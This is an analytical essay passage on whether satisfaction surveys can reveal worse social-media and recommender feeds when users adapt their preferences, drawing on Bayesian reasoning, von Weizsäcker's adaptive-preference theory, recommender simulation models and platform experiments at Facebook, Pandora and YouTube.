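Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change someone's confidence. Suppose that half of all feeds are good and half are bad by the stated standard. If 80 per cent of users with good feeds say they are satisfied, and 40 per cent of users with bad ones, then the chance that a satisfied user's feed is good is

P(good | satisfied) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.67

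Before she answered, the chance that her feed was good was 50 per cent, so her answer is fairly good evidence. If adaptation raises the satisfied share among users with bad feeds from 40 to 75 per cent, the same calculation gives 52 per cent, and her answer provides almost no evidence.

The share reaches 75 per cent only if seven in eight users with bad feeds have adapted, assuming that adapted users answer just as users with good feeds do.

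| Users with bad feeds who have adapted | Satisfied with a bad feed | Chance that a satisfied user's feed is good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 67% |
| Half | 60% | 57% |
| Seven in eight | 75% | 52% |
| All | 80% | 50% |

Someone who says that the reader's score of 4 shows nothing is therefore claiming that adaptation is very common. If half the users with bad feeds have adapted, a satisfied answer is still evidence that a feed serves its user, though weaker evidence than it looks.

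Adaptation weakens dissatisfied answers as evidence less than it weakens satisfied ones. Without adaptation, a dissatisfied answer lowers the chance that the feed is good from 50 to 25 per cent. If adaptation leaves 75 per cent of users satisfied with bad feeds, a dissatisfied answer lowers that chance from 50 to 44 per cent, a change of six points. A satisfied answer then raises it by only two points.

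A company can also collect more answers. If ten people use the same version of a feed, answer independently and all say they are satisfied, the chance that the version is good rises to 66 per cent even with adaptation, about as high as a single answer raised it without adaptation. With a large survey, the company could easily distinguish a feed that satisfies 80 per cent of its users from one that satisfies 75 per cent. But it would have to know beforehand that bad feeds score 75 per cent. If it knew only that they score somewhere between 40 and 80 per cent, then however many people it surveyed, a result of 78 per cent could come from a good feed whose users are slightly harder to please or a bad feed whose users have adapted well to it.

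A bad feed can also get a high satisfaction score without any adaptation if dissatisfied users leave, because a survey of current users covers only those who remain. Suppose 40 of a bad feed's 100 users are satisfied. If 30 of the dissatisfied users leave, 40 of the remaining 70 are satisfied, and the score rises from 40 to 57 per cent. *Stay or Stray* (2026) models a recommender system in which this kind of selection could arise. The system serves a majority with popular tastes and a minority with niche ones, and the chance that a member of either group turns up changes with what the system recommends.

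### Two feeds and two verdicts

Users can rate a single feed, but they can also compare two. Suppose a user compares feeds A and B twice, once when she is used to A and once when she is used to B. If she has a definite preference each time, her two answers can combine in four ways.

| Used to A, she prefers | Used to B, she prefers | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | A suits her better |
| B | B | B suits her better |
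| A | B | Nothing yet, since she prefers whichever feed she is used to |
| B | A | Nothing yet, since she prefers whichever feed she is not used to |

The first two pairs support a conclusion because her verdict stays the same when her habits change. They could still mislead if both verdicts rest on the same mistake, for instance if she tried the other feed too briefly to learn what was in it. In the third pair, she would be content with either feed once she got used to it. That may be a reason not to change her feed, but it doesn't show which feed is better. The fourth pair may only reflect boredom.

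Lowered expectations don't affect this kind of comparison between feeds. In the model, a reader prefers a feed with a quality of 8 to one with a quality of 5 by three points, whichever she is used to. But if a survey asks her only about the feed she is used to, she answers 0 whether its quality is 8 or 5.

### Improvements that don't go round in circles

The third pair is a problem for economists, who measure welfare by people's preferences. Elster's farm labourer would give this pair if he always preferred the place where he was living. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, the economist von Weizsäcker (2013) compares such preferences to a measuring rod that changes length with the table it measures. He adds that such a rod could still be useful to someone who knew how its length changed.

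He calls preferences "adaptive" if anyone who prefers y to x while used to x would also prefer y to x once used to y. For example, someone who lives in Berlin but would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after moving there. If preferences follow this pattern, a user who prefers the unfamiliar feed would prefer it whichever feed she was used to. In that case, if the newspaper reader says after a year of clips that she would rather have the feed with local reports, she would still prefer it once she got used to it. If she says she prefers the clips, her answer doesn't show which feed she would prefer if she were used to the local reports.

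von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, says that his meaning is closely related to Elster's, and he mentions sour grapes. But Elster reserves the term for the results of a hidden process that relieves frustration, whereas von Weizsäcker's definition covers any tendency to rank one's present situation higher than one would from elsewhere, whether it comes from frustration, from habit or from knowing the familiar option better. He gives the example of the Prussian kings, who had great trouble getting their subjects to eat potatoes, although the subjects later preferred them. He even counts fixed preferences as a special case. And whereas Elster thinks adaptation makes preferences a bad guide to welfare, von Weizsäcker thinks preferences that change can be a guide to welfare only if they are adaptive.

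His reason concerns improvement sequences, which are series of small improvements. In such a sequence, a person moves to a situation she prefers at the time, gets used to it, moves to another that she now prefers, and so on. If the sequence could lead back to where it began, it could leave her no better off. This can easily happen to someone with what von Weizsäcker calls "anti-adaptive" preferences, who wants B when she has A and A when she has B.

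His theorem states that adaptive preferences rule out such circles under three further conditions. First, preferences must be continuous, so that a tiny change in the goods or in a person's habits doesn't reverse a clear preference. Second, people must always want more of every good. Third, preferences must meet a technical condition called regularity, which concerns the curve through all the bundles of two goods that a person likes exactly as much as a given bundle. If a change in her habits changes that curve, the old and new curves may meet only at the given bundle. With more than two goods, he also assumes that any two-step improvement could go through a mixture of its first and last bundles.

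He proves a simpler version by assuming that people are happiest with a bundle once they are used to it. Each step in an improvement sequence then raises a person's happiness, and getting used to the new bundle raises it further or leaves it unchanged. Since her happiness rises at each step and never falls, she can't return to her starting point.

A small example shows why he needs the extra conditions:

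| Used to | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| A | B, A, C |
| B | C, B, A |
| C | A, C, B |

These preferences fit his definition of adaptive, but a person who has them will move from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, and welcome every step. If A, B and C are feeds, a company that compares them two at a time could find that she prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, whichever feed in each pair she is used to. Each comparison supports a conclusion about two feeds, but the three conclusions can't be combined into a ranking of all three.

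According to von Weizsäcker (2014), in *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, the converse also holds, so improvement sequences avoid circles if and only if preferences are adaptive. With one more assumption, that what people end up buying at given prices doesn't depend on their earlier tastes, every bundle can be given a fixed number V such that a sequence of improvements leads from x to y exactly when V(y) is greater than V(x). This offers a way to resolve the third pair of verdicts, because B ranks higher if a series of welcome steps leads from A to B and none leads back. His latest account of the theory is a 2024 book, *Freedom and Adaptive Preferences*.

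How far any of this applies to feeds is doubtful. People don't always want more posts of every kind, and a user's time is limited. The theory also treats a change as an improvement if the person prefers it at the time. Suppose the newspaper reader liked each month's feed a little more than the last as clips replaced the reports. The theory would then rank her feed of clips above the one she started with, and anyone who thinks she has lost something important would reject that ranking.

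Vanberg makes a similar objection in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, using alcohol and tobacco as examples. Von Weizsäcker assumes that people would choose a path of improvements over staying where they are, even knowing that their preferences will change. This is plausible for learning the piano but much less so for acquiring a drinking habit. Vanberg also worries that the fixed ranking could justify coercion. If B ranks above A, an official could force someone to take B although she still prefers A, because she would have come to prefer B through small steps. A platform could defend an unpopular redesign in the same way. Vanberg adds that if the aim is to let people choose for themselves, nobody needs a single correct ranking.

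Even when its conditions hold, the theorem is about which option people prefer, not how satisfied they are. In the expectation model, the reader always prefers the better feed, so a series of changes she prefers can't lead her back to the feed she started with. But her satisfaction returns to 0 after every improvement, which violates the assumption behind the simple proof. The theorem therefore gives some support to surveys that ask users to compare feeds, but none to star ratings.

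One of von Weizsäcker's examples suggests that a short test can underestimate how much behaviour will change, even though it exaggerates the lasting loss of satisfaction. He considers two goods and lets present tastes depend on an average of past consumption. With the values he chooses, doubling the relative price of one good immediately cuts a person's consumption of it, relative to the other, to 71 per cent of its original level. As her tastes adapt to her new habits, that ratio falls to 50 per cent. Similarly, if a feed makes local reports harder to find, a short test will underestimate how far reading of them eventually falls. Users' satisfaction, however, will be lowest at the start, before their tastes adapt.

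### Models of feeds that change tastes

Computer scientists have modelled such changes in recommender systems directly. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, turned three effects known from psychology into equations. They describe a user's tastes as a list of numbers, π, and each item by a matching list, v, and calculate her rating of an item from the two. Their equation for hedonic adaptation, the tendency of happiness to return to its usual level after a change, is

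πₜ₊₁ = πₜ + γ·(π̄ − πₜ)

where π̄ is a fixed baseline and γ is the share of the gap that closes at each step. This has the same form as the expectation model, but something different is moving. In the expectation model, the user's standard moves towards the feed. In the model of Curmei and colleagues, her tastes move back to where they started, whatever the feed shows her. Adaptation in their simulations therefore limited how far a feed could change people.

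Users' tastes change through mere exposure, in which people come to like what they see often. Each item shown moves a user's tastes a fixed share of the remaining distance towards it. With a share of 0.1, which Curmei and colleagues used in their simulations, twenty near-identical clips in a row would move the user's tastes 88 per cent of the way towards the clips.

The third effect that Curmei and colleagues model is closest to the expectation model. A user's liking for an item grows if the item beats a weighted average of her past ratings and shrinks if it falls short. When the simulated system kept showing such a user her favourite item, she liked it more and more until her expectations caught up. Small disappointments then compounded until she was completely bored, and later the cycle began again. Curmei and colleagues knew of no psychological evidence for such swings and did not test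 their models on platform data.

They also built a system that recommends only items in the direction the user's tastes have just moved. By pushing her tastes further that way, it achieved higher average ratings and more varied consumption than the system that would be best for a user with fixed tastes. A company that looked only at ratings and variety would have chosen it.

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, had modelled how a feed narrows. Their system gives each item a score s, which is positive if the user will probably like the item, and turns it into a predicted chance σ(s) between 0 and 1. The true chance is a little more extreme than the prediction:

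true chance = σ(s) + γ·α·r(s), where r(s) ≈ 2.33·s·e^(−s²)

Here γ is how easily the user is influenced, and α keeps the result between 0 and 1. If γ and the score are both 0.5, the system predicts a 62 per cent chance that she will like the item, but the true chance is 79 per cent. At a score of 2 the two figures differ by less than one percentage point, because her opinion is already firm. When she likes more items than the system predicted, it raises its scores, and her preferences move again. Kalimeris and colleagues proved that, if the items are varied enough and the system's initial estimate of the user's tastes is not neutral, that estimate becomes more extreme at every step and never settles. In their simulations, users became almost certain to like some items and to dislike the rest, and the system mostly recommended items like those it had favoured from the start.

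If the likes in this model stood for satisfied survey answers, satisfaction would rise as the feed narrowed. This would make the survey more misleading than if satisfaction only returned to its usual level. If 90 per cent of users were satisfied with a feed that narrowing had made bad, and 80 per cent with a good feed, a satisfied answer would lower the chance that the feed is good from 50 to 47 per cent.

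Curmei and colleagues object that the model may get cause and effect wrong, because in it the system's estimate of a user's tastes directly changes those tastes. A user in the model can drift towards an item she has never seen, just because the system scores it highly.

Kalimeris and colleagues also reported a three-week experiment on Facebook users who saw borderline nudity in more than a quarter of their videos. Facebook cut the ranking scores of these videos to a tenth of their usual value for about 37,000 users and left the scores unchanged for a group of the same size. Likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2 per cent in the first group. This suggests that the ranking had been showing these users more of the videos than suited them. It fits poorly with the idea that they had come to like the videos more and more, since they should then have interacted less when the videos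 became rarer. The experiment did not measure users' tastes or satisfaction.

In more recent models, users play a more active role. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), a user who reacts to the system's influence by consuming less can prevent her opinions from drifting in the long run. She misses some content, but under certain conditions she is better off than a passive user.

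*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) uses data from online shopping and music streaming to simulate users who sometimes ignore recommendations and choose for themselves. Users who relied more on recommendations could appear to consume a wider range of items. But when the researchers held that reliance constant and followed users over time, each user's range shrank under every recommender they tried. When the simulated users choose for themselves, they can pick only from items they are aware of, so the neighbour who has never seen a local report in her feed would have no local reports to pick.

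*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes to limit how far and how fast a system may change people's preferences. It compares a user's preferences under the system with those she would have developed under a baseline policy, and adds up the differences over time. This comparison could show that the reader's tastes had moved a long way even if her ratings had stayed at 4. The result would depend heavily on the baseline, since an unranked feed would have shaped her tastes too.

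Engineers have good reasons to keep up with users' current tastes instead. Li and colleagues decided against steering Kuaishou's ranking with a frozen reference model because it would soon be out of date as users' interests and satisfaction changed. But if expectations have fallen from 8 to 5.3, as in the first example, a system that learns only from the latest answers will treat a feed of quality 5 as almost exactly what users want.

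## Whether people become content with a worse feed

In the expectation model, a user whose feed suddenly gets worse recovers most of her satisfaction within ten weeks. A platform could test whether real people do the same by giving a random group of users a worse feed for a year or two and asking them every month how satisfied they are. Platforms have run experiments of that length, but their published results are mostly about how much people used the service. Some of the evidence on satisfaction therefore has to come from psychology and from surveys of people who lost income.

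### Making the best of what one can't change

*Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) reports a survey of 288 Democrats, Republicans and people with no party before the 2000 US presidential election. The researchers varied what participants read about George W. Bush's and Al Gore's chances, then asked how desirable each man's presidency would be. When their own candidate seemed likely to lose, partisans thought less of him and better of his opponent. The paper calls the second reaction "sweet lemons". People with no party didn't adjust their opinions. In a second survey, about 200 students judged possible changes in tuition fees, and again only those with enough at stake adjusted their opinions.

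People can start to rationalise an outcome before it happens, and they do it most when they care about the outcome. A reader who loved her local newspaper would be more prone to sour grapes than a neighbour who never thought about it. This kind of adaptation is probably rare for the many small feed changes that nobody cares much about.

How final the loss seems also matters. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012), Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons asked people about new restrictions, such as lower speed limits in cities. Participants who read that a restriction was certain to take effect liked it more than a comparison group did and cared less about the freedom they would lose. Those who read that there was still a small chance of stopping it liked it less than the comparison group did and valued the freedom more.

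A platform that announces a redesign and invites comments might therefore get angrier ratings than one that presents the same redesign as settled. These experiments show how people respond to a loss they know about. The newspaper reader got neither kind of announcement and may not have known about her loss.

Sjåstad, Baumeister and Ent (2020), in *Greener Grass or Sour Grapes?*, came closest to testing whether people still enjoy getting something they had played down because it seemed out of reach. Their six experiments had 1,304 participants in all. In the basic design, people took a practice round of a test, and the researchers told a random half that they had done badly. That half expected to be less happy with a top score in the real test than the other half did. But when everyone later received a top score, both groups were equally happy about it.

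Their opinion of success had changed, but they could still enjoy it as much as before. If sour grapes work the same way in feeds, a reader who says she wouldn't care for local reports may be wrong about how she would react to them. This supports Elster's suggestion of bringing the option back. But in all three sets of experiments, opinions adjusted within a single session or survey, so the results don't show whether such opinions last for months.

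### Getting used to less money

Income is a better guide to the long run, because surveys have followed the same people for many years. In *Are One Man's Rags Another Man's Riches?*, Burchardt (2005) used ten years of annual interviews from the British Household Panel Survey to see how satisfied people were with their incomes after a rise or a fall. People soon got used to rises, and were then no more satisfied than those who had always had the higher income. They adapted much less to falls, and were less satisfied than those who had always had the lower income.

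*Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi, 2016) used yearly interviews with almost 54,000 people in Germany between 1985 and 2012 to test whether people get used to being poor. Life satisfaction dropped when people became poor, dropped more the poorer they were, and hardly recovered while they stayed poor. Clark and colleagues also looked for a cause of poverty that people do get used to and found none.

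This counts against the view that contentment proves nothing, since poverty was its leading example. It also counts against the expectation model, in which satisfaction recovers from a fall as quickly as it settles after a rise. If users resemble these people, the adjustment share for losses should be much lower than the invented figure of 0.2 a week, and a satisfaction survey would keep detecting a loss for years.

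The comparison has two limits. First, Clark and colleagues compared people with themselves before they became poor, so their result concerns people who have known something better. Nussbaum's village women had not, Sen's satisfied poor man may not have, and the neighbour who joined after the local reports had gone never saw the better feed. Second, poor people are reminded of what they lack whenever a bill arrives, while users get no such reminder of a missing post. People may keep minding the losses they notice and still be content with a feed whose losses they don't notice.

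### Nine years without advertisements

Since 2013, Facebook has kept a random 0.5 per cent of its users in a holdout, a long-term comparison group that sees no advertisements in the main feed. Facebook assigns people to the group when they join and never moves them. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) compared how much people in this group and ordinary users valued the service.

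They measured value by what people would accept to give it up. In March and April 2022, 53,083 users in 13 countries each received one take-it-or-leave-it offer, chosen at random from nine sums between $5 and $100, to deactivate their accounts for a month. Users knew that some of those who accepted would get the offer for real, so they had a reason to answer honestly. In effect, the researchers then fitted a curve to each group's answers:

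P(reject) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁·ln(offer)))

The median valuation is the offer that half the group would reject, equal to e^(−β₀/β₁). It was $31.95 a month for users without ads and $31.04 for users with them. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.43).

One explanation is that ads bother users little, or that the products people discover through them make up for the nuisance. Another is that both groups have got used to what they have. Users with ads would then expect them, and users without ads wouldn't realize they were better off, so the two groups would value their own versions of Facebook equally.

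The second explanation is weaker than it looks, at least if it means lowered expectations. A user considering the offer compares Facebook with a month without it, and lowered expectations shouldn't affect that comparison. If ads make the service worth $5 a month less to her, she should be willing to give it up for $5 less.

A different kind of adaptation could still produce the result. Users may have learned to scroll past ads without taking them in. If so, the ads once annoyed them but no longer do, so the ads really do them little harm now, and adaptation has made them better off. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't distinguish this from ads that never bothered anyone, because they measured valuations only once, after years of exposure.

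The researchers split users into three groups by how long they had been on Facebook. If people start out annoyed by ads and get used to them, the newest third should show a gap that the oldest third doesn't. None of the three groups showed a significant gap. But the median user had been on Facebook for more than 11 years, so many in the newest third had probably also had plenty of time to adapt.

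The price people put on Facebook may also be too blunt a measure of its feed's quality. People would miss their friends, groups and messages, which are the same with or without ads. The valuations did rise with time spent on the platform and length of membership, so they reflected some differences between users. But the study could reliably detect only a difference of $3.18 a month or more, about a tenth of the total valuation. That happens to equal what Facebook earned per user per month worldwide at the time. Ads could therefore have lowered the typical user's valuation by nearly as much as they earned Facebook, and the study might well have missed it.

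Users who hated the ads might have left before anyone could survey them, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little sign of this. The median length of membership was only 11 days longer among users with ads. When the researchers added enough hypothetical long-standing members to the ad-free group to close that gap, and gave them all either the lowest or the highest valuation, the difference between the groups was still not significant. However, only 3.1 per cent of those who saw the survey invitation in the ad-free group responded, and 2.4 per cent in the other group. Four of the seven researchers worked at Meta, and a fifth had done so during the research.

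Users' behaviour did not match their valuations. Those with ads spent 9.4 per cent less time on Facebook, a difference far too large to be chance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that ads may send people to other sites or replace posts that would have held them longer. They consider the valuations a better measure of welfare than time spent. They report no satisfaction scores for the two groups, so the experiment can't show whether the kind of survey that platforms use to rank posts would have detected the difference.

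### Listeners who drift away

Pandora, an American internet radio service, ran the experiment that best shows how people's response to a worse service develops over time. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which varied how many ads almost 35 million listeners heard between June 2014 and April 2016. Pandora interrupted the music three, four or six times an hour, playing one ad each time, two ads each time, or alternating between one and two. Each listener stayed in one of the nine resulting groups for 21 months. Because Pandora couldn't always find an advertiser, the group assigned the fewest ads heard 2.7 an hour and the group assigned the most heard 5.0.

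The gap in listening between the groups widened for a whole year and levelled off only after 12 to 15 months, when it was about three times as large as an experiment of a month or two would have found. If listeners had got used to the extra ads, the gap should have opened early and then closed. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports that listening also took over a year to settle in a later Pandora experiment, which covered more than seven million users over 18 months.

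In the final month, each extra ad per hour reduced total listening by 2.1 per cent. Goli and colleagues broke this down:

| What changed | Effect of one more ad an hour | Share of the decline |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of listening on a day with any | −0.40% | 18% |
| Days of listening, among people still active | −0.95% | 42% |
| Chance of listening at all that month | −0.92% | 40% |

Listeners started fewer sessions, and some stopped listening altogether, but sessions lasted almost as long as before. Subscriptions to the ad-free version rose with the number of ads. Goli and colleagues think listeners gradually learned that the service had got worse and changed their habits in response.

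Behaviour changed more in the long run than at first, as in von Weizsäcker's example of two goods, so a two-week test would underestimate the negative effects of extra ads.

Many listeners could still have adapted to the ads. At the end, the group with the most ads had only 2 per cent fewer weekly listeners than the control group. Nearly everyone stayed, and Goli and colleagues have no ratings showing whether those listeners still minded the ads. Some may have stopped noticing them while others grew more irritated, and the average would reflect the second group's response. So few departures would barely change a satisfaction score. If 60 of 100 listeners are satisfied and two of the dissatisfied ones leave, the satisfied share rises only from 60 to 61 per cent. A high score among Pandora's remaining listeners would therefore need another explanation.

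The Pandora and Facebook experiments both indicate that people use a service less when it has ads. The line that Goli and colleagues fitted to their nine groups implies, if it continues down to zero ads, that ordinary Pandora listeners listened about 7 per cent less than they would have without any. On Facebook, the figure for time spent was 9.4 per cent. Comparing these figures for use removes most of the apparent disagreement between Pandora's finding that ads drive people away and Facebook's finding that they hardly matter. The experiments can't be compared on how people valued the service, because only Facebook's measured it.

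### When the ranking itself gets worse

Ads are an addition to a feed, and it is less clear that they make a good model for a feed whose posts have become worse. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, collected evidence on that from a day-long workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Three of their examples changed direction over time:

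| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook ranks with fewer signals of quality | After a month, most measures of activity are up, with about 0.4% more posts viewed | After two years, activity is down |
| YouTube demotes "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | After three weeks, viewing time is down 0.5% | After three months, it is higher than in the holdout |
| Facebook sends only relevant notifications | Time spent falls | After a year, it is up |

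The Facebook ranking test is the closest thing to a deliberate experiment on a degraded feed. For a random group of users, Facebook removed several terms from the formula that ordered their posts, most importantly those that held back clickbait and pages that exist mainly to show ads. A company that looked only at the first month would have concluded that people liked the result, but in the long run these users used the app less.

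Microsoft deliberately gave some users of its search engine, Bing, less relevant results. At first they put more effort into rewording their searches. Then they gradually lost confidence in Bing and came back less often.

If these users had become content with what they got, and contented users keep coming back, their activity should have recovered, but it declined. They may never have become content, or their satisfaction may have recovered and they used the feed less anyway because clickbait gave them fewer reasons to open it. Only satisfaction ratings collected throughout could show which happened, and Sigerson and colleagues report none. The answer may not matter much to a company that wants to know whether its feed has got worse, because in either case two years of behaviour contained information that a month of it did not.

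Reversals like these are unusual. Most participants in the workshop didn't consider them a common problem, and thought the published literature makes them seem more common than they are because they make better stories. In 95 per cent of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision to launch would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. Microsoft once looked for a test in which a significant effect in one direction became significant in the other, and found none. But the participants named changes to quality signals, the kind of change at issue here, as one of three areas where reversals are more likely.

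Long experiments on bad feeds are also scarce, because companies stop tests that are obviously going badly. The tests that continue are of changes that did no great harm at first. This could bias the evidence in either direction, because it leaves out feeds so poor that users would never have got used to them, and perhaps also some that users would have come to accept after a bad start.

Some effects fade over time, as we would expect if people adapt. When Pinterest, a site for collecting and sharing images, began putting badges on its app, its number of daily users rose by 7 per cent. The gain later shrank to 2.5 per cent, presumably because people had got used to the badges. Participants in the workshop agreed that such novelty effects are common but disagreed about how often they would change a decision. One platform discards the first few days of data to avoid them.

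On the whole, the platform experiments agree with the panel studies. People who lose income stay dissatisfied, and people who get a worse service keep using it less. In the psychology experiments, by contrast, participants persuaded themselves to accept a restriction within minutes. Whether people can leave doesn't fully explain the difference, because people don't get used to poverty even though they can't easily leave it, just as they can't avoid a speed limit that is certain to take effect.

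A better explanation may be that the researchers asked different questions. Kay and colleagues and Laurin and colleagues asked for opinions of an outcome, whereas participants in the panel studies rated their satisfaction with their income or their life. It may be easier to change one's opinion of a loss than to stop feeling it. The people who had supposedly failed the test fit this explanation well, since they played down the value of success and then enjoyed it. If so, the wording of a feed survey matters. People can rationalise their answer to "Is this post worth your time?", but may find it harder to rationalise how they feel after an hour of scrolling. This is only a guess, because no experiment on feeds has compared the two kinds of question over time.

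### More of the same news

A feed can also narrow without any item in it getting worse. In *More of the Same?* (2025), Kasangu, Starke and Trattner tested how people respond to news that closely matches what they have read before. Of the 200 people they recruited online, 166 completed both parts of the study. Participants first browsed up to 30 recent articles from outlets such as Reuters and the BBC and saved at least five. Forty-eight hours later, they returned to a new feed. For 81 of them, 70 per cent of the articles resembled those they had saved, compared with 30 per cent for the other 85.

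Participants with the closely matched feed said that 71.5 per cent of the articles felt familiar, against 36.5 per cent in the other group. Yet both groups rated the variety of their feeds almost identically, at 3.80 and 3.82 out of 5, even though the two feeds were built in opposite ways. This gives some support to the idea that users can be unaware of narrowing, though the measure of variety was weak and the researchers had to drop one of its three questions.

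Satisfaction with the chosen articles was 4.15 in the closely matched group and 4.34 in the other, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.144). People who found their feed more familiar did not rate its recommendations as better. A study of this size could reliably detect only a gap of about 0.36 points or more, so a modest effect in either direction is still possible. The questions also concerned the articles people had picked, so someone who found five good articles in a dull feed could truthfully report liking them.

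Clicks per person fell from 5.9 to 5.5 in the closely matched group and from 5.8 to 4.1 in the other. Kasangu and colleagues describe this difference in trend as not significant, although its p-value of 0.045 is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If the difference is real, the less familiar feed reduced clicks without reducing satisfaction. Ranking by engagement would have favored the familiar feed, but ranking by satisfaction would not.

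Two very different feeds got much the same satisfaction rating after one visit each, before anyone could have got used to either. So if satisfaction stays level while a feed narrows, a critic can't infer that users have adapted, because the satisfaction question may never have been sensitive to narrowing. Forty-eight hours is also far too short for tastes to shift. Participants' liking for 12 news topics hardly changed, as one would expect if adapting to a change in recommendations takes the three to six months that Stray and colleagues suggest.

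*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports a Spotify experiment that tested whether podcast recommendations have lasting effects. Personalised recommendations had large effects on what people listened to during the experiment, but those effects shrank quickly after it ended and in some cases vanished. Listeners had followed the recommendations without acquiring lasting tastes. By Elster's test, that looks more like habit than learning, and it suggests that a feed's influence may be easy to undo. But the exposure was brief, and Spotify also varied how often it showed podcasts on its home page in the following months, which makes the later comparison less reliable.

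YouTube diversified the recommendations on its home page for more than four months, and more people watched at least one video a day. Sigerson and colleagues note that this effect grew with time. So the users who kept the less varied page did not get used to it and catch up. The difference between groups also grew over time among Pandora's listeners.

### Heavy users and the algorithm

The experiments do not show that people come to like the feeds they use most, though one poll might appear to. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports a 2026 survey of Americans. Overall, 46 per cent preferred chronological feeds and 26 per cent preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users of social media, the figures were 38 and 44 per cent respectively.

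Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) interprets this as adaptation, with the most frequent users getting used to the algorithm and even learning to appreciate it. That could be right. If heavy users started out with the same preferences as everyone else, 18 in every 100 of them have since come to prefer the algorithm. About ten of those 18 could have started with no clear preference, since people without one make up 28 per cent of the public but only 18 per cent of heavy users. Only about eight would then have had to switch from preferring the alternative.

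Self-selection explains the figures equally well, because people who enjoy algorithmic feeds have more reason to spend time on them than people who dislike them. If those who prefer algorithmic feeds are about twice as likely to be heavy users as those who prefer chronological ones, an overall split of 46 to 26 in favor of chronological feeds becomes 38 to 44 among heavy users without anyone changing their mind. Pandora's experiment showed this kind of sorting, since listeners given more ads listened less often or left, and those who minded ads least presumably stayed.

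Age complicates both accounts. In an earlier YouGov poll, adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds by 51 per cent to 30, while older adults preferred chronological ones by 57 per cent to 16. If the heaviest users are mostly young, their preference may reflect their generation more than their hours of use. Algorithms may also work better for heavy users. Someone who scrolls for three hours a day gives the system far more data than someone who looks in on Sundays, so she may prefer the algorithmic feed because it is better for her.

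There is one hint that some people changed their minds. In March 2023, only 38 per cent of adults under 30 preferred an algorithmic feed, 13 points fewer than in the later poll. The polls were at most about three years apart, and only about a quarter of the 18-to-29 age group is replaced in that time. For turnover alone to explain the rise, the share preferring algorithmic feeds would have to be about 50 points higher among the newcomers than among the people they replaced. Unless the samples or the wording of the question differed, some people who were in the age group for both polls have probably come to like algorithmic feeds more. The polls don't show whether these people adapted or the feeds improved.

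YouGov's forced choice also makes people look more divided than they are. In an earlier YouGov survey that asked about each system separately, 76 per cent called it a good idea for platforms to show posts chronologically and 48 per cent said the same of ordering them by algorithm, so at least 24 per cent approved of both. A small change in habit might lead these people to choose differently when they can pick only one, and calling that a change of values would be misleading.

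To separate adaptation from self-selection, a pollster would have to question the same people more than once, ideally when they join a platform and again a year later. Heavy users who already preferred algorithmic feeds when they joined selected themselves, while those who came to prefer them later adapted, learned or got a better feed. Both effects are limited, since 38 per cent of the heaviest users, who have spent the most hours with algorithmic feeds, would still prefer chronological order.

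## Whether users change their verdict when they see the alternative

Many people polled about which kind of feed they prefer may have used only one kind for years. Elster's reversal test and Khader's definition of an adaptive preference both imply that people who have adapted should change their minds once something better becomes available. Some researchers have tested this by showing users the posts that a ranking had left out. Others have moved users to a different feed, or off the platform, for weeks or months.

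### Seeing what the feed left out

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, for *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]* (2015). They asked each participant whether a public post by an imaginary friend would appear in their feed. Twenty-five of the 40 didn't know that Facebook left posts out of their feeds. When these participants missed a friend's post, they thought they had scrolled too fast or checked Facebook too rarely.

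Neither years of membership nor number of friends made a noticeable difference to whether participants knew about the filter. Those who knew had all used settings to adjust their feeds, and they opened Facebook about 27 times a day on average, compared with 7 for the others. It seems that a user can look at a filtered feed for years without discovering the filter. More people have probably heard of feed algorithms since then, but a user can know that a filter exists without knowing what it removes.

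The researchers then used an app called FeedVis to show participants what the filter had removed. One column showed every post by the participant's friends from the past week or less, and the other showed only the posts that Facebook had included in the feed. Nineteen participants were dissatisfied or angry about the missing posts, including some who had known about the filter. Seven of those who hadn't known about it had assumed that certain friends never posted. The newspaper reader would make the same mistake if she assumed that the reports were missing because the council had had a quiet month.

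One woman had noticed that she never saw a particular friend's posts and concluded that the two of them weren't close, "so that's fine". This resembles sour grapes, because the friend's absence from the feed had lowered her opinion of the friendship. When she saw posts that Facebook had hidden, she was "super frustrated" and said she would have liked to see them. By the follow-up some months later, she had stopped using Facebook.

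Most participants reacted more mildly. When Eslami and colleagues let them correct the ranking, they moved 43 per cent of their friends between the categories "rarely shown", "sometimes shown" and "mostly shown". But when given ten shown posts and ten hidden ones, they moved only 17 per cent. Twenty-one participants came to appreciate the filter during the session. Participants were glad to have missed many of the hidden posts, such as birthday greetings between other people.

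People may know that they want to hear from a brother and still find most of his posts dull. That would explain why participants objected more to how the filter treated their friends than to which posts it chose. But they could also see which posts Facebook had shown or hidden, which may have encouraged them to leave things as they were. The audit of Twitter avoided this problem by mixing its two sets of tweets.

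Two to six months later, the researchers emailed all 40 participants, and 30 replied. Twenty-four said they were at least as satisfied with their feeds as before the study, and six said they were less satisfied. Even if all ten who didn't reply had become less satisfied, the 24 would still be a majority.

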